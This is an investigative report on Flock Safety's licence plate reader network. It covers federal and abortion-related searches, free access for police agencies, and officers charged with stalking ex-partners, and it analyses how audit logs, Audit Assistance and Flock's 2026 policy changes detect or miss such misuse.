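Illinois forbids police to share plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations. In August 2025, Evanston ordered Flock to shut down the city's 19 plate readers after the state found that federal agents had been able to query Illinois data.

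In Washington state, the Redmond city council switched off the city's cameras after learning that the Border Patrol had accessed the Flock system in nearby Auburn. Redmond's police chief said that nothing similar had happened in his city. Techdirt countered that a query run elsewhere on behalf of a federal agency could still return Redmond's sightings. That would depend on Redmond's settings at the time, but the chief couldn't rule it out just by asking his own officers.

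### The abortion case in Texas

In May 2025, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched about 83,000 Flock cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The stated reason was "had an abortion, search for female", according to 404 Media, which found the entry in audit logs.

Sheriff Adam King denied that the investigation was about the abortion and said his office had been worried about the woman's safety. Flock took the same position, describing the case on its website as a search for a missing person, and criticised the reporting.

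Court records that 404 Media and EFF published in October 2025 contradict that account. A Johnson County detective wrote in an affidavit that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus". The woman's alleged romantic partner had reported the abortion to the deputies, who logged evidence of it and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The investigation stayed open for weeks, and detectives interviewed the woman and read her text messages about the abortion.

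The affidavit is much better evidence than the later statements, because a detective swore to it and it concerns what the deputies did. It contradicts King's claim that the investigation had nothing to do with abortion, and it makes Flock's description of an ordinary missing person case seriously misleading. The deputies could still have feared that she was bleeding while also wanting to know whether they could charge her.

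404 Media also reported that the sheriff's office wrote its safety explanation afterwards, once it had learned of allegations that the partner was abusive. If the allegations are true, police searched a national camera network for a woman after a report from the man she may have needed protection from.

Langley was still disputing the story in August 2026. In a call with police and officials in Ohio, he called 404 Media's article "entirely false" and argued that the woman couldn't have been under investigation for having an abortion because that was legal in Texas. Texas bans nearly all abortions, although its ban exempts the pregnant woman from prosecution. That exemption is a reason she couldn't have been convicted, but it doesn't rule out an investigation, and the affidavit shows that deputies asked prosecutors about charges.

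The case also shows that a local policy can do little once a department has joined the national network. Police in a state that protects abortion could have refused to help Johnson County if a deputy had telephoned them, but nobody asked them because they had already opened their cameras to agencies in other states.

### Police who had no contract

At least eight Arizona law enforcement agencies searched Flock's network without buying cameras or holding a paid contract. They ran over 110,000 searches in roughly four years, according to *Arizona law enforcement quietly tapped Flock’s national database through no-cost deals* (Markovich, 2026), an investigation for the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting. Some of the agencies got access through other agencies, and some through free agreements with Flock. Officials said Flock had in some cases approached them with the offer.

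Markovich took the figures from the website Have I Been Flocked, which had collected audit logs that other agencies released, then checked whether each Arizona agency in the logs had a contract. The total is probably a large undercount because the site has logs from only a fraction of Flock's users.

Phoenix police ran more than 100,000 of the queries. Jeri Williams, the police chief at the time, signed a free agreement with Flock in June 2021, although the department already had Motorola cameras and access to Motorola's national lookup tool. The agreement never went before the city council. An estimated 200 or more officers used Flock, averaging roughly 500 queries each.

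These figures measure access and do not show whether anyone abused it. A city spokesperson said Flock had helped police solve murders and missing person cases and identify suspects in the shooting of an officer. Other departments said they had reviewed their own use and found no misuse. The stronger complaint is that elected officials had no chance to set rules. Lauren Kuby, a Democratic state senator, called the agreements a "massive loophole".

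Phoenix chose not to renew its agreement in the summer of 2026, but Markovich found that its police kept running queries for months after the agreement expired. The city's spokesperson blamed Flock for being slow to remove the officers' access. Flock should have closed the accounts, but officers also chose to keep using them.

Free access makes it harder to tell what a city has achieved by cancelling its cameras, because the city may stop adding sightings to the network while its police keep searching everyone else's. Free access also makes it easier for the data to reach federal agencies. Blasius (2026) reports in *Your car is being tracked by Flock cameras* that this possibility already worried Arizona residents in June 2026.

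### Flock's own staff

Flock's employees can also see some customers' cameras. In April 2026, 404 Media reported that sales staff had used video from the Marcus Jewish Community Center in Dunwoody to demonstrate the company's products. The feeds showed a children's gymnastics room, a playground, a school and a pool. One reason listed in the access records was a "potential sales call".

Langley apologised to the centre for "poor judgment", and the company promised more transparency and stronger privacy rules. It also said, "Claims of inappropriate conduct by our employees are false."

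Both statements could be accurate if Flock meant that its staff had permission. Dunwoody was a "development partner", Flock's term for a customer that lets the company's employees use its cameras for testing and demonstrations. But agreeing to help test a product doesn't mean agreeing to appear in a sales pitch, and the children in the gymnastics room hadn't agreed to either. Flock's denial is a reasonable response to any suggestion that employees were spying on children for their own purposes, but it doesn't address the objection that the company shouldn't have used those feeds for sales at all.

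Dunwoody's city council voted unanimously in April to keep Flock's plate readers under a new contract, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). The city also bought a year of Flock's software for emergency dispatchers for $15,000.

At the November hearing in West Virginia, Haley first said that Dunwoody was the only municipal development partner whose feeds Flock staff could access. He then withdrew the statement and acknowledged that there were others, but didn't name them.

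Lawmakers also asked about public records from Dunwoody, which show that a Flock employee created a user account in September 2025 with two-factor authentication and query auditing switched off. There may be an innocent reason, such as testing, but Haley declined to give one, saying he would be speculating.

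## Police officers who used the network to track people they knew

An officer with a Flock login can look up a plate in seconds without a warrant, and some officers have looked up their wives, former girlfriends and those women's new partners. By December 2026 prosecutors had charged dozens of these officers, but few cases had reached a plea or a verdict.

### The competing counts

Published totals rose from 18 in June 2026 to 279 in October. Police and reporters had started looking harder, but the totals also count different things.

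TechSpot reported that at least 18 officers had been accused of using Flock to stalk former partners, a figure that does not include officers accused of other misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Several police officers arrested for using controversial Flock AI license plate reader* repeated 404 Media's view that these cases were a small part of a larger problem.

In August 2026 The Washington Post published a broader investigation, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). After reviewing thousands of pages of court and police records, the Post's reporters found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers of any make without authorisation, 46 of whom had used Flock. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner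 or a woman he wanted to meet. *Cops Across The US Are Being Fired For Misusing Flock Camera Data* (Richman, 2026) attributed more than 50 cases to Flock alone, which is slightly too many.

The longest list is *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026). It listed over 100 incidents in mid-August and more than 150 by 24 August, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). The Institute for Justice listed 197 by early September and 279 by mid-October.

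The database has 279 entries and covers fixed plate readers of every make. Of these entries, 36 are misreadings or police mistakes, and nearly 30 more concern matters such as improper sharing between agencies. About 215 concern personal or unexplained use, but some of those involve dispatchers and civilian staff, so 279 is not a count of officers who abused the system.

For stalking alone, the best source is a separate list, the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). It listed about 30 cases in early August and 92 by late November. The institute labels 86 of the 92 as Flock cases, but at least one label looks wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Kyle Rector, a former Kansas detective charged with tracking his estranged wife, allegedly used a competing system called ELSAG.

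New cases were still appearing in December, when two officers in southern Illinois faced charges, according to DeFlock The USA's *When the Watchers Get Watched* (2026).

Many of the newer entries describe queries from 2024 or 2025 that nobody had noticed at the time, so the rise since June is poor evidence that misuse was increasing. In a USA Today interview carried by the Arizona Daily Star, Langley said departments had identified more misuse since Flock introduced Audit Assistance, its tool for flagging unusual queries, earlier in the year.

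### The police chief in Braselton, Georgia

Marci Bakely's ex-boyfriend, Michael Steffman, was the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. He knew when she had been to the supermarket or the doctor, and she couldn't work out how. She put up cameras around her home in Jefferson, 15 miles away, and three times asked a mechanic to check her car for trackers. In July 2024 he told her in a text that he had looked her up on Flock, and said he wouldn't "ever look again".

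Months later Bakely entered her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a site that collects released audit logs. Steffman had looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times. He searched for Bakely's car over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m., and stopped in August 2025, so he probably made most of those searches after his promise.

That August she asked for a restraining order. A judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but denied the order, saying she had no evidence of current stalking. The judge suggested she complain to the sheriff's office, which passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. The bureau arrested Steffman in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and misuse of plate readers. He died in April 2026, before trial, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

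### Other cases

Lee Nygaard, the police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, ran 164 queries on his ex-girlfriend's car between June and October 2023 and 64 on her new boyfriend's. He also allegedly followed the couple in his police vehicle. Nygaard resigned and admitted acting out of jealousy, according to TechSpot. The institute's list records no criminal charge.

In Milwaukee, prosecutors say officer Josue Ayala ran 179 queries in about two months in 2025 on a woman he was dating and her former partner. According to court documents cited by Duffy, 124 of the queries were on the woman. Ayala gave "investigation" as his reason every time, though police had no active investigation involving either plate, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. Both targets found the queries on Have I Been Flocked. Prosecutors charged Ayala in February 2026 with one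 misdemeanour count of attempted misconduct in public office, and he resigned in March. The department then withdrew Flock access from most of its officers.

Tehrangi Chapman, a detective assigned to investigate Ayala in the Milwaukee case, now faces charges of misconduct in public office and misuse of a GPS device. Chapman allegedly used Flock to track two people over a year. According to the criminal complaint, Chapman admitted putting a tracker on a car.

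Christopher Goodson, an officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched the network for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, about once a day. Police arrested him in August 2026.

Later that month, police in Kentucky arrested an officer accused of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*. The officer appears to be Asad Zahir of Shively, who the institute says faces several charges over Flock searches for his child's mother in early 2026. She already had an order of protection against him, but he still had access to Flock.

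Laurie Moore, an investigator in Albany County, New York, faces criminal charges over more than 4,000 queries starting in December 2024. About 3,000 of them were allegedly for an ex-girlfriend's car.

The best example of Flock's own tool exposing misuse is in Albany, Georgia, where the police department fired five officers in July 2026 after Audit Assistance flagged signs of misconduct. Authorities arrested all five. The institute's entries don't identify the people the officers looked up, so these may not be stalking cases.

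Prosecutors have since alleged larger numbers of searches. James Heneghan, a sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 queries on his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted officer Zachary Klein on 100 felony counts. He allegedly looked up an ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. His department switched off all its Flock cameras.

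These totals reflect how persistently an officer searched more than how much the officer learned. An officer who checks a plate ten times in an evening may get the same sighting each time, while a single search can return a month of someone's movements.

### What the cases have in common

Most of the known targets are current or former partners, and the Post found that the vast majority were women. Some of the accused, including Moore, are women. Officers often also looked up other people in the target's life. Jarmarus Brown, an officer in Orange City, Florida, ran at least 69 queries on his girlfriend's plate, 24 on her mother's and 15 on her father's, according to court records obtained by 404 Media.

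Officers also gave official-sounding reasons for personal searches. Cristian Morales, an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, labelled his queries "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. Elizabeth Snowman, an officer in Mooresville, North Carolina, allegedly entered traffic offences and burglary when she looked up her boyfriend's ex-wife 31 times. Skylar Thompson, then a sheriff's deputy in Indiana, allegedly passed off more than 2,000 queries on his girlfriend's plate as city planning duties, according to WRGA's *Ex-Indiana deputy charged with felony for allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). City planning should have looked strange on a deputy's account, but a false entry such as "investigation" is harder to spot because honest officers write it too.

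Matthew Binford, an Indianapolis officer, allegedly used a colleague's login to look up his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Searches made this way appear in the audit log under the colleague's name.

The queries usually went on for months. Police in Katy, Texas, fired Sergio Rodriguez, who allegedly tracked his ex-partner for 11 months. Nathan Rome, a Louisiana deputy, looked up his former fiancée thousands of times over several years. The sheriff's office fired him only after a reporter asked about it. His former fiancée told investigators she had known about the queries.

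The Institute for Justice found that most incidents were discovered after victims went to the police, typically with a broader complaint about stalking. Internal investigations first uncovered only a few. At least five of the 92 cases on the institute's list began with a reporter's inquiry. In Orange City, a colleague noticed Brown looking up his girlfriend while they sat in their patrol cars.

It can be hard to get the authorities to act on a complaint about a police officer. Alexandria Griffith of Leechburg, Pennsylvania, said the police and the district attorney's office dismissed her repeated warnings about her husband, officer Michael McSherry. Within days, according to a police report, he came to her parents' home with a gun and shoved her and their four-year-old son. McSherry disputes that account but told the Post he regretted misusing a plate reader, which came from a Flock competitor.

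Some officers targeted people outside their own relationships. San Jose police fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's car for a drug suspect. Deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, ran more than 100 queries on a man, allegedly in retaliation for a complaint he had filed against one of them.

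### What officers learned that they couldn't by following a car

An officer who follows a car learns where it goes from then on, but by searching the network he can also see where it went before he became suspicious. At the rate Norfolk's cameras recorded the two drivers who sued the city, 30 days of records would include roughly 80 to 120 sightings, each with a time and place.

An officer can also search far beyond his own town. *'Good Officer' Resigns After Using Flock Cameras To Stalk His Wife* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Joshua McDaniels, an officer in Apache Junction, Arizona, used Flock to track his wife to a city 50 miles away. He allegedly asked another department to check its cameras too, calling it a welfare check. McDaniels resigned.

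Queries can reveal places the target has kept secret. Victor Heiar, a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, described to his ex-wife the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday and the day care centre their children attended. She told police she had hidden the centre's location from him out of fear.

Bakely's mechanic could not have found a tracker, because Steffman was using cameras on public roads. A driver might notice a patrol car behind her and can remove a device from her car, but she can't tell when someone looks up her plate.

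Flock's hotlists can also alert officers when a camera reads a listed plate. A Florida sheriff's deputy added an actress he had met on the set of a television production to a similar watch list in Guardian, a competing plate reader tool. He nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her, according to a police report and his dashboard video.

Some officers treated a sighting, or the lack of one, as proof of what a woman had done. Morales allegedly used Flock to check whether his pregnant girlfriend had gone to a clinic to seek an abortion, then texted her that he had verified she hadn't. "You continue to lie," he added. McSherry sent his wife a screenshot of her plate with the message "Plate readers dont lie". But cameras miss some cars and don't cover every road, and a sighting doesn't show why somebody made a trip. Steffman once wrongly accused Bakely of going to see a man.

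An officer can frighten someone even with inaccurate or incomplete information. Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said abusers want to seem all-knowing. Victims, she said, "just have to believe that at any moment you could be" watching.

### The charges

Stalking is the most serious of the common charges. Prosecutors generally have to prove a pattern of conduct that harassed or frightened the victim, so the charge fits Heiar's messages to his ex-wife better than it fits an officer who looked up a plate and told nobody.

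Unlawful computer access is a common alternative charge, and prosecutors in Florida and North Carolina have used it. It is a difficult charge to bring because the officer had a valid login. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who looked up a plate for money hadn't broken the federal computer fraud law, because he was entitled to use the database. Most of the charges in these cases are under state laws, which can be broader.

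Wisconsin prosecutors have charged officers with misconduct in public office. In Texas, the indictment against Klein accuses him of misusing the system for a "nongovernmental purpose," intending to benefit himself or harm someone.

At least eight states have made misuse of plate readers a separate crime, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Under these laws, prosecutors don't need to show that the victim knew about the tracking or was afraid. Georgia makes the offence a misdemeanour "of a high and aggravated nature", and prosecutors there can add a felony charge of violating the oath of office. Two Savannah officers face both charges, each for about 400 queries.

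Georgia accounts for 21 of the 92 cases on the stalking list, though only about 3% of Americans live there. This doesn't show that its officers behave worse, since Georgia is Flock's home state, has many of its cameras, and has a specific law and a state bureau that investigates these cases.

George Oppedyk, then sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, looked up his wife's car hundreds of times and said he was checking "the system's reliability". The state's attorney general said his office couldn't prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and that misusing a plate reader wasn't a standalone offence in Idaho. He is working with legislators to change the law. Oppedyk left office more than two years before his term ended.

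### How the cases have ended

On the institute's stalking list, 35 of the 92 entries mention no arrest or charge, so its statement that nearly all of the listed officers faced criminal charges and lost their jobs no longer fits the list. Police had referred several of those 35 cases for criminal investigation. One Texas lieutenant who had looked up several people dozens of times was suspended for two days.

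Between them, the institute and the Post report six cases that ended in a conviction, a guilty plea or a plea of no contest, in which a defendant accepts punishment without admitting guilt. Robert Josett, an officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to several charges in April 2026. The other five, with their sentences, are:

| Officer | Plea or verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Heiar, Kechi, Kansas | Guilty plea: computer crime and stalking | 18 months' probation |
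| Jarmarus Brown, Orange City, Florida | No contest: unauthorised use of computers | Five years' probation and a $618 fine |
| Coty Hall, Niceville, Florida | No contest: computer misuse, stalking and battery | Probation |
| Alexander Vanny, Riverside County, California | Jury conviction on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorised access to data | Six years in prison |
| Michael McSherry, Pennsylvania (not a Flock case) | Guilty plea: stalking and official oppression | About 11 months served in jail |

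Vanny's sentence is a poor guide to how courts will treat officers who only ran searches, because prosecutors said he had also followed his former fiancée and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom. His lawyer said he had acted out of concern for her.

Most of the remaining criminal cases date from 2026 and are probably still open. Morales, for example, pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial in August 2026.

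### Why nobody knows the true rate

Flock has about 140,000 active users a month. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) calls publicly reported misuse "rare". David Ulevitch, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs Flock, told the Post that the 40-odd cases known at the time were "an infinitesimally small number".

The Post's 46 Flock cases amount to about 1 for every 3,000 of the 140,000 users. The institute's October database has roughly 215 entries on personal or unexplained use, or about 1 for every 650 users. The apparent rate rose more than fourfold in under three months, too quickly to reflect a change in how officers behave.

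Both fractions include only people who got caught. If police and reporters find half of all abusers, 1 in 650 becomes 1 in 325, and if they find a tenth, it becomes 1 in 65. Nobody has measured what share they find. The fractions are also too high in one respect, because the cases span several years, during which more than 140,000 people must have had access.

The known cases also probably over-represent officers who revealed their use of the network, because people who don't know they are being tracked have no reason to complain. Steffman told Bakely about Flock, Brown showed his girlfriend videos of her own car, and McSherry sent a screenshot.

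Some departments that looked closely found several cases. The institute's database lists seven employees of the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned or lost their jobs in August and September 2026. Other departments might find as many if they looked, but departments with a known problem are more likely to look. Independent auditors could estimate much better how common this misuse is by checking the logs of departments chosen at random.

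It is also unclear whether Flock has made police misconduct more common. Langley points out that officers were looking up their exes and their daughters' boyfriends in police databases long before his company existed, but there is no comparable rate of misuse for those older databases. The harm also differs, because motor vehicle records show a car owner's registered address, while Flock can show where she drove last night.

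Ulevitch argued that the officers caught so far would have escaped discipline without Flock. The logs provided much of the evidence against them, and an officer who follows a car leaves no such record. But without plate readers, these officers couldn't have made those queries. Langley said that Steffman, the Braselton chief, "was going to do this, one way or another". Steffman might well have harassed Bakely anyway, but he would have had trouble following her from a police station 15 miles away.

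## How misuse is detected, and how it is missed

Flock logs every query an officer runs, but the log is useful only if somebody reads it. The ex-girlfriend of Michael Steffman, the Georgia police chief, had to find his queries about her car herself.

### What the audit log records

An entry in the audit log shows who ran a query, when, how many cameras it covered and what reason the officer gave. Some entries also have a case number. Officers can't simply erase these records, according to Flock Safety's *What Happens If Law Enforcement Misuses the Flock System*.

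A department can read a log of its own officers' queries and a separate network log of other agencies' queries on its cameras. About 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU, so a small town's network log can include queries from Texas.

Since 11 December 2025, the network log has left out officers' names, licence plates and vehicle fingerprints. Police said Flock made the change to protect officers and active investigations, in a reply to a records request quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The concern is reasonable because a released log can connect a person's plate to a reason such as "drug trafficking" even if they did nothing wrong. But now only an officer's own department can see whether the officer has looked up one plate repeatedly, which is the clearest sign of stalking.

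Even a complete network log can be too long to read. Outside agencies queried the cameras in East Hampton Village, New York, more than 5.4 million times in the 12 months to February 2026, according to The East Hampton Star. At ten seconds per entry, checking them all would take 15,000 hours, a year of full-time work for seven or eight people.

Software can sort that many entries, but it relies on what officers typed. Police in Columbus, Ohio, audited almost 20 million queries and found more than 15,000 related to immigration, only one of them by a Columbus officer, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). If the audit relied on stated reasons, the true number could be higher, as in Denver.

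### Why a stated reason proves little

Commenting on local records in Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025), Dave Maass, director of investigations at EFF, described an audit covering 11.4 million queries nationwide over six months. Users entered only "investigation" as the reason for about 14.5% of them, or roughly 1.65 million, and only dots for another 22,743.

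Those records showed that the sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, ran more than 6,700 queries between January 2024 and July 2025 with no reason beyond "investigation" or a variant of it. Staff also entered "f" 806 times, "hunt" 24 times, and terms such as "cooch" and "freddy". A spokesperson declined to explain these terms because some of the investigations were still active. That might justify keeping a suspect's name private, but it is a weak reason for not explaining an entry like "f". Department policy required deputies to document their use of Flock in reports, but the reporters couldn't check whether they had done so because the case number column in the released log was blank.

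The spokesperson also said the department's own audits had never led it to discipline or retrain anyone. In the city of Waukesha, which has its own police, an officer entered a single full stop as the reason for nearly 400 queries. The police there gave the officer extra training after the Wisconsin Examiner asked about it.

A vague reason for a query is also poor evidence of abuse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 queries is personal, and officers give "investigation" as the reason for half of those. If they give the same reason for 14.5% of their genuine queries, only about 1 in 290 "investigation" entries is personal. An auditor who followed up every such entry would spend nearly all their time checking legitimate queries.

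Flock has tried to make the reasons officers give for searches more useful. Since December 2025, officers have had to choose a type of offence from a list before running any query, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The system also withholds an agency's data if a query contains a keyword blocked for that agency. Flock introduced an earlier version of this block in June 2025, but officers soon learned that the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to the ACLU.

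The list of reasons prevents joke entries, but an officer who wants to look up his wife can choose "burglary" as easily as he could type "investigation". Have I Been Flocked adds that Flock doesn't log the queries it blocks. If so, an officer whose query is blocked can try again with another reason, and an auditor won't see the first attempt.

In Athens, Georgia, Nick Barker, a supervisor of crime analysts, told a podcast that local police had "a very strict LPR policy" and needed a law enforcement purpose for every query. Weeks later, the police department fired him for allegedly repeatedly looking up his ex-wife's car in 2025, WUGA (2026) reported. The department began investigating only after she complained, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Athens-Clarke County police fire employee over alleged Flock camera misuse*.

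### What Audit Assistance catches

In 2025, Flock Safety promised to release a tool by the end of the year that would use AI to alert administrators to suspicious queries. It launched Audit Assistance in April 2026, as part of a package announced in Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026).

The tool compares queries with an agency's normal use, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (2026). Besides flagging repeated lookups of one plate, it can flag an officer who looks up the same plate under several case numbers, as Techlicious (2026) explains. Flock hasn't said how many lookups trigger a flag.

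Audit Assistance should easily catch an officer who looks up his ex every day, but a patient officer could learn nearly as much with far fewer queries. If his department keeps sightings for 30 days, each query can show him a month of her movements, so about 12 queries would cover a year. A detective might well look up a suspect's car that often. With seven-day retention, the officer would need about 52 queries, which would be harder to hide.

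An officer could also enter a real case number. If he uses the number of one open burglary case every time, his queries will look like persistent detective work. To catch him, somebody would have to open the case file and notice that the plate has nothing to do with the burglary.

Checking for queries outside working hours helps only a little. Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* analysed Steffman's lookups, treating noon to midnight as his typical hours. About 80% fell within those hours, so this check would have missed them.

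Comparing officers with their own agency can also miss misuse that is common there. If many people in a department look up friends and relatives, the software's baseline for normal use will include those queries.

Still, audits have caught misuse that might otherwise have continued. At least three of the five officers arrested in Albany, Georgia, faced only one or two counts of misusing plate data, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI (2026)), so an audit can apparently find even small-scale abuse. In Conyers, also in Georgia, an internal audit led to the arrest of a dispatch supervisor accused of using Flock more than 30 times for personal reasons between April and July 2026. Police there asked the GBI to investigate on 21 July, and it arrested her the next day (GBI (2026)).

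The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August after learning of alleged misuse through Flock's voluntary audit function, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

The ACLU points out that successes like these don't show whether Flock's audits catch 95% of abusers or 5%. An expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) welcomed the tool but said departments shouldn't replace human auditing with it until there was evidence that it worked.

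Flock could get that evidence by planting fake stalking queries in the logs of willing departments and counting how many the tool flags. It could vary how often the planted queries occur and whether they have real case numbers.

### The work behind each flag

An audit can leave a police agency with many searches to investigate. In Hall County, Georgia, the sheriff's internal affairs unit used an audit from Flock to review 758 queries and flagged 85 (11%) as anomalous or suspicious, according to WSB-TV's *Deputy suspected of misusing Flock resigns, 7th departure from same sheriff's office* (2026). The office later linked some of the 85 to homicide investigations, stolen vehicles and arrest orders, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). So probably fewer than 11% of the 758 queries were improper, unless the reviewers missed improper queries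 among the rest.

A reviewer may need to find the case file, check whether the officer was on duty, identify the car's owner and question the officer to settle a doubtful query. If each review took 15 minutes, 758 queries would take one person about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work, and the suspicious ones would take much longer than 15 minutes each.

Gainesville Times' *Exes, relatives and 182 unexplained searches* (2026) reports that the internal affairs records filled nearly 300 pages. One deputy couldn't explain about 182 of his queries, more than twice as many as the review had flagged for the whole office. The two totals evidently count different things, and investigators may have found more queries when they examined individual deputies. Another deputy admitted looking up his former girlfriend and her relatives.

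The office referred the cases of all seven employees who left for possible criminal charges.

Sheriff Gerald Couch said that police had failed, but that Flock had also "failed from the beginning" by not providing audit tools. Flock replied that it had kept detailed audit logs since "Day 1", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hall, Gwinnett law enforcement agencies pledge tougher rules for using Flock cameras* (2026). Both claims are largely true, because keeping a log is different from providing a tool that picks out suspicious entries. Georgia agencies mostly began finding misuse after Flock released such a tool, which supports Couch.

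Departments could have found some of the misuse by reading their own logs. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters from the news outlet TCPalm noticed unusual patterns in the sheriff's audit data. That led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, according to the Institute for Justice (2026).

Couch has since cut the number of people with access from 124 to 24. This may do more against misuse than any software, because fewer people can abuse the system and supervisors have fewer accounts to check. In neighbouring Gwinnett County, where police fired three officers who now face criminal charges, supervisors must evaluate the justification for each query.

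Flock's system flagged 32 queries by police in McDonough, Georgia, from January to July 2026, and the department found all 32 legitimate, according to WSB-TV. Police didn't explain why the system had flagged them, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. Without seeing the queries, an outsider can't tell whether the flags were false alarms or the department accepted weak explanations from its own officers.

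Internal review is weakest when the person misusing the system is in charge of it. East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle* reported that someone in the Idaho sheriff's office noticed a large number of "test" queries in the log, which belonged to the sheriff.

An internal affairs investigation at the University of Georgia found that Ben Stephens, an IT employee of the campus police, had run 85 unauthorised Flock queries. He had administrative access but no authority to investigate crimes. His queries concerned a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife, according to ABC News. Hall County's total was also 85, but those were flags rather than confirmed violations.

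Even when a department disciplines an officer, the public may not find out. Georgia's police standards council had 38 open cases over alleged Flock misuse in early September 2026. Departments must report arrests, dismissals, demotions, suspensions of at least 30 days and resignations during an investigation, but they don't have to report reprimands or shorter suspensions, according to WSB-TV.

### The August changes and the December promise

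On 13 August 2026, Flock announced that all police customers must adopt Audit Assistance by the end of the year. Langley wrote that more than a third had already adopted it voluntarily. Flock will also lock out users whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator reviews that activity. Flock did not say in the announcement who would review a police chief's activity. The trade magazine Security Management noted that many of the changes will work only if customers enforce them.

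By the end of the year, police will also have to enter a case code for every query. Flock has offered this as an option since July 2025. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the query for review.

Langley told the BBC that the ACLU and EFF were right to want case numbers, adding, "I think it should be required" (quoted in EFF's *Too Little, Too Late*, 2026). The ACLU still objected that Flock was making a failed measure mandatory, since officers had already found it easy to give false reasons. A case number is better than a stated reason such as "investigation" because a supervisor can check it against a file, but it helps only if someone does so.

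Another change lets a city choose which offences outside agencies may investigate with its cameras, so it could allow searches about stolen cars and block those about immigration. The ACLU called this a repeat of Flock's earlier blocks. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* found it unclear what would stop an officer from lying about the offence.

Flock cut its default retention period to seven days for new police customers. A department can still keep sightings for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. EFF considered the shorter default the most consequential change, partly because Flock has sometimes charged customers extra for longer retention. The ACLU wants a limit of 48 hours.

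Evidence Mode could weaken the seven-day limit. Flock says it will preserve data "when a search is tied to a case number". If that happens automatically, an officer who enters a false case number could keep his target's sightings for longer.

Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, dismissed the changes as "window dressing" because officers would still decide for themselves whom to look up. Rankin and Lauer report that he wants judges to decide. Flock told Axios that the changes followed a year of listening to customers, communities and civil liberties groups. Langley said they would let cities use the system in line with their own values, which answers some complaints about sharing but not Frommer's objection.

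The auditing and case code rules apply to police customers. Capelouto pointed out that businesses and homeowner associations also use the cameras, often with less oversight.

When Flock announced layoffs on 2 December 2026, it also promised a new product within weeks to strengthen protections against misuse of its plate readers. According to ABC News, the company didn't specify how the safeguards would work. It is too early to judge whether the product will address false case numbers or patient abusers, the main gaps in Audit Assistance.

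### Checks from outside the department

According to Langley, more than 1,500 agencies have published a Flock transparency portal, under a third of the more than 5,000 that use its technology. A portal shows the agency's policy, retention period, sharing partners and query activity. Residents can learn from it that their police share data nationally, but query totals don't show whether an officer is stalking someone. If a department runs 3,000 queries in a month and 30 of them are for an officer's ex-wife, a resident who sees only the total has no reason to be suspicious.

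The victims in Braselton and Milwaukee found the queries about their cars on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects released audit logs. The site can reveal misuse that supervisors and software might miss, because a driver knows immediately when the officer who looked her up is her ex-boyfriend.

But the site covers only agencies whose logs have become public, so a driver who finds nothing can't be sure that nobody looked. And because Flock removed plates from the network log, the site can no longer find a particular car in newer copies of that log. It would need the log of the department whose officer ran the search.

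Some states require audits by law, including Minnesota, which requires an independent audit of plate readers every two years. According to Minnesota Security Consortium's *2025 ALPR Audit (FLOCK System)* (2025), the Hennepin County sheriff hired an outside organisation that doesn't operate or have access to the county's Flock system to compare the department's use of plate readers with the state statute. This is a narrower task than finding out whether each query had an honest purpose.

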